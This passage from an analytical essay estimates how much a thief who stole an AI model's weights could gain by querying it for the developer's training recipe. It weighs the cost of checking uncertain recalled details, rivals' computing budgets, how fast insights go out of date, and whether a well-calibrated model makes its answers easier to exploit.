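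The illustrative model shows how much of the saving the uncertainty removes. Suppose the thief wants 40 useful findings, and a finding is worth the same whether it comes from the stolen list or the thief's own ideas. The thief first tests the answers that pass the filter, then turns to the rejected answers or their own ideas, whichever takes fewer tests per success. The table gives the total number of tests the thief needs.

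| Thief's own ideas that work | No stolen list | List with the false details marked | Filter passes 10% of false details | Filter passes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 800 | 40 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 in 10 | 400 | 40 | 164 | 200 |
| 1 in 4 | 160 | 40 | 92 | 156 |

If only one in 20 of the thief's own ideas works, a perfectly marked list saves 760 tests and an unmarked one saves 600, so the uncertainty removes about a fifth of the list's value. The filter doesn't reduce the total number of tests here, because even the answers it rejects are right more often than the thief's own ideas. If one in four of the thief's ideas works and half of the false details pass the filter, the stolen list saves only four tests out of 160, so the uncertainty removes almost all of its value.

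Laboratories do not publish how often their ideas work, but *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough indication from AI agents. It analysed 24,008 attempts at RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, and found that failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the money spent. This is closest to the middle row, although it measures the share of spending that failed, not the share of ideas.

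### How much a true hint helps

The model counts every true detail as a useful finding, but experiments with AI agents suggest that even accurate hints can be hard to use. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned 19 successive improvements from the nanoGPT contest into tasks. An agent received the training code of one record and had to match the next. In some versions it also received a description of the change, which the researchers had checked for accuracy, as pseudocode, plain text or a short paper.

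An agent's score was the share of the human speed-up that it recovered. If the next record cut the training time from 300 to 200 seconds, an agent that reached 260 seconds scored 40%. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% on average. With pseudocode, OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40%, and its best result with all three kinds of hint was 46%. DeepSeek's R1 generally did worse with a single kind of hint than with none, apparently because it wrote faulty code when it tried complicated changes.

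Those models date from early 2025, and newer agents do much better without hints. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested 18 models on the contest's optimizer version. They had no internet access and no description of a method better than the baseline, only the information that one existed. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap between the baseline and the human record in 8.7 days on eight H200 chips, which would cost about $3,300 at $2 per chip-hour.

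The models had probably read about similar methods in training, so this search had some guidance. None of them produced a fundamentally new method, and the changes that worked all resembled published ones. A thief's agents could therefore rediscover ordinary improvements cheaply, which lowers the value of stealing them. The result is weaker evidence that agents could rediscover unusual secrets that nobody outside the developer has described.

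Two other experiments gave agents genuine information about how to do a task and found modest or mixed benefits:

- Liu and colleagues had agents reproduce results from 15 papers. Some agents received the paper and its code, while others received a reorganised package that included settings and implementation details missing from the paper. The package raised the success rate from 57.4% to 64.4%.
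- *When AI Designs AI* (2026) compared agents with and without human reference papers and code. The references improved performance in 20 of 36 comparisons and reduced it in 15. However, the agents opened only 5.4% of the references they received, so the result says more about how little they used them than about what the references were worth.

Records of failures have similar limits. Liu and colleagues found that giving agents a record of earlier dead ends sped up their work on open-ended tasks but could keep a capable agent from trying approaches outside that record. These experiments suggest that a perfectly marked list would be less useful than is assumed in the model. Because none of them included false hints, they can't show how much damage invented details would add.

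### From single settings to a whole recipe

A thief who wants to copy an entire recipe needs many details to be right at once. Suppose a recipe has twelve settings, each with a 90% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all twelve are right is 0.9¹², or 28%. In the first example, only 64% of the answers that passed the better filter were true. Twelve such answers would all be right about once in 230 attempts.

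Errors in a recipe may not be independent. If all twelve settings came from one configuration file that the model had stored either completely or not at all, the chance that all of them were correct would be close to 90%. If the model had confused two runs, the thief could get a recipe that was internally consistent but belonged to a different model.

However, a recipe can be useful even if parts of it are wrong. Many settings tolerate some error. In the experiments by Lourie and colleagues described earlier, more than a quarter of randomly chosen combinations came close to the best result for a model with 134 million parameters. If each of twelve settings has a 90% chance of being right, the recipe contains 1.2 errors on average, and the thief can look for them by changing one setting at a time. Trying five values for each setting this way takes 60 runs, while trying every combination would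 take about 244 million.

Tuning settings one at a time fails when they depend on each other. In Prime Intellect's experiment, Fable 5 eventually ran out of single changes that helped and began to find pairs of changes that made the model worse individually but better together. Other strong models went back to settings they had already tested. Claude Opus 5 set a new record by retuning one optimizer setting after other parts of the recipe had changed. Testing every pair among twelve settings, with five values each, would take 1,650 runs. Those runs would cost about $5,000 for a model with 124 million parameters and about $50 million for one a hundred times larger.

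Mistakes can also build up when each step depends on the one before. Zhao and colleagues tested this by having o3-mini reproduce successive contest records, starting each time from its own previous code instead of the genuine record. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started from the genuine code, it had recovered about 60% of the second. All the hints were accurate, so these losses came only from carrying them out. A thief with some false details would have both problems.

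A stolen recipe would probably have gaps too. Liu and colleagues checked 23 machine learning papers against 8,921 requirements that experts had listed for reproducing them. The papers fully specified only 45.4% of the requirements, and missing hyperparameters accounted for 26.2% of the gaps. Competent engineers routinely fill such gaps by tuning. A thief who already has to tune dozens of unstated settings may not lose much if a few more are doubtful.

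### Who can afford to check

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a stolen training recipe is worth little to anyone without the computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out. A thief needs the same resources to check the recipe. The uncertainty therefore protects least against the rivals who could do the most with it.

In the illustration, testing the 44 filtered claims at 12.4 billion parameters would cost $5.4 million. That is about 0.1% of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024, but nearly 4% of MiniMax's $141 million. At 124 billion parameters, the same tests would cost 11% of OpenAI's spending and almost four times MiniMax's. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in one year as MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) combined, and that laboratories with less computing power find it harder to run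 experiments.

Well-funded laboratories may still hesitate to test stolen claims, because they could use the same chips to test their own ideas. Their researchers probably also have better ideas than most, which would put them nearer the bottom row of the earlier table. A poorer laboratory has more to gain from each true detail but can run fewer tests. It might do best to use the stolen answers for a single problem, such as a recurring kind of training failure, instead of trying to rebuild the whole recipe.

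Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a thief without the necessary resources could sell an insight to someone who has them. The buyer of a list of uncertain claims would have to pay to check them, and so should pay less for the list. The seller could raise the price by demonstrating a few claims that are cheap to test. This would be little evidence for the expensive ones, since the model may have recalled a common learning rate and invented an account of what happened in a large run.

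These resources matter even when a model's advertised cost is low. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of its V3 model. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, that figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and analysts have put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A rival with only a few million dollars could pay for one run of that size but would have little left to find out which parts of its recipe were wrong.

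### What delay costs

Some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks, while others may stay valuable for years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this period an insight's *shelf life*. It ends when a better technique replaces the insight or others discover it independently. A thief who spends four months checking a stolen technique loses half its shelf life if rivals would have found it after eight months, but less than a tenth if it would have stayed secret for five years.

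A thief with enough chips can test 44 claims at the same time, so the 16 false ones waste computing power but don't cause a delay. Delay comes from work that has to happen in order, such as tuning one setting before the next or waiting for a long run to finish. A thief with few chips has to queue the tests, so false details also slow the work down.

Faster AI progress would make each month of delay set the thief back further. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If techniques also go out of date 1.9 times as fast, an advantage that once lasted eight months would last about four. This extrapolation is rough because the estimate concerns benchmark results,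 not how long techniques remain useful.

### Whether AI agents make checking cheaper

AI agents can take over much of the work of setting up tests, watching them and reading the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's own researchers use them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that better models may not account for the whole increase, because researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents.

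Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, which a thief testing many settings would need constantly, but only 25% of the time at writing code to run and serve models. The median researcher's use of agents would cost $2,400 a day at list prices.

Using an AI agent to do the work helps most with small tests, where labour costs more than computing. Four runs of the 124-million-parameter model cost about $12 in the illustration, far less than an engineer's time to write and check the code. At 12.4 billion parameters, the same four runs cost $120,000, so even a free agent would hardly reduce the total. If the stolen model is a capable agent, the thief can use it to test its own answers and pay only for the chips it runs on.

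Agents can make mistakes that a thief would not notice. In Prime Intellect's experiment, weaker models gave up on whole groups of ideas after a single run, or took crashes in their own code as evidence that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful technique because of its own programming errors. A thief relying on such an agent could reject a detail that the stolen model had recalled correctly. The stronger models repeated borderline results with three random seeds and used eight only when the result seemed worth it. The Rundown AI suggests that laboratories may need to spend more time on replication and review as agents produce more candidate improvements.

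Agents also make it easier to search without stolen answers, perhaps by suggesting better ideas as well as by running more tests. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent, Codex, helped to generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. They still criticised agents' research judgement. In the illustrative model, if better agents raise the share of a rival's own ideas that work from one in 20 to one in four, a stolen list can save at most 120 tests, down from 760. Agents therefore make stolen answers easier to check and exploit but also less worth stealing, and there is no evidence yet on which effect is larger.

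### Why a more useful model is easier to read

A developer's own researchers want their assistant to show when it is guessing. If it gives them a learning rate from an old run, they need to know whether to use the number or look it up. A thief also needs to know which numbers are guesses, and stealing the weights gives the thief the model's ability to show this.

Calibration alone would not help either of them. In the example with 200 details, a model that gives every answer a 20% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated, because 40 of them are, but its confidence does not separate the true answers from the false ones. Suppose a better model accurately gives 30 of the answers a 90% chance and the other 170 a chance of about 8%. The first group contains 27 true details, so the thief finds nearly as many as with the 70% filter, but with 30 tests instead of 44 and without building a filter.

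The gain is larger for a whole recipe. If twelve settings each have a 90% chance of being correct, the thief does not know which ones to doubt. If the model instead gives ten of them a 99% chance and two a 45% chance, the average is still 90%, but the thief can keep the ten and tune only the two. Trying every combination of five values for each of the two settings takes 25 runs, and the chance that the other ten are all correct is about 90%.

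A developer could avoid part of this trade-off by having its assistant look up training details in company records, which a thief who copied only the weights would not have. But this protects the developer only if the weights hold little of the recipe or the model's confidence remains a poor guide to which details are right. Training the same model to recognise what it knows, so that it looks up an answer only when it needs to, would give the thief the reliable confidence signal that the lookup was meant to replace.
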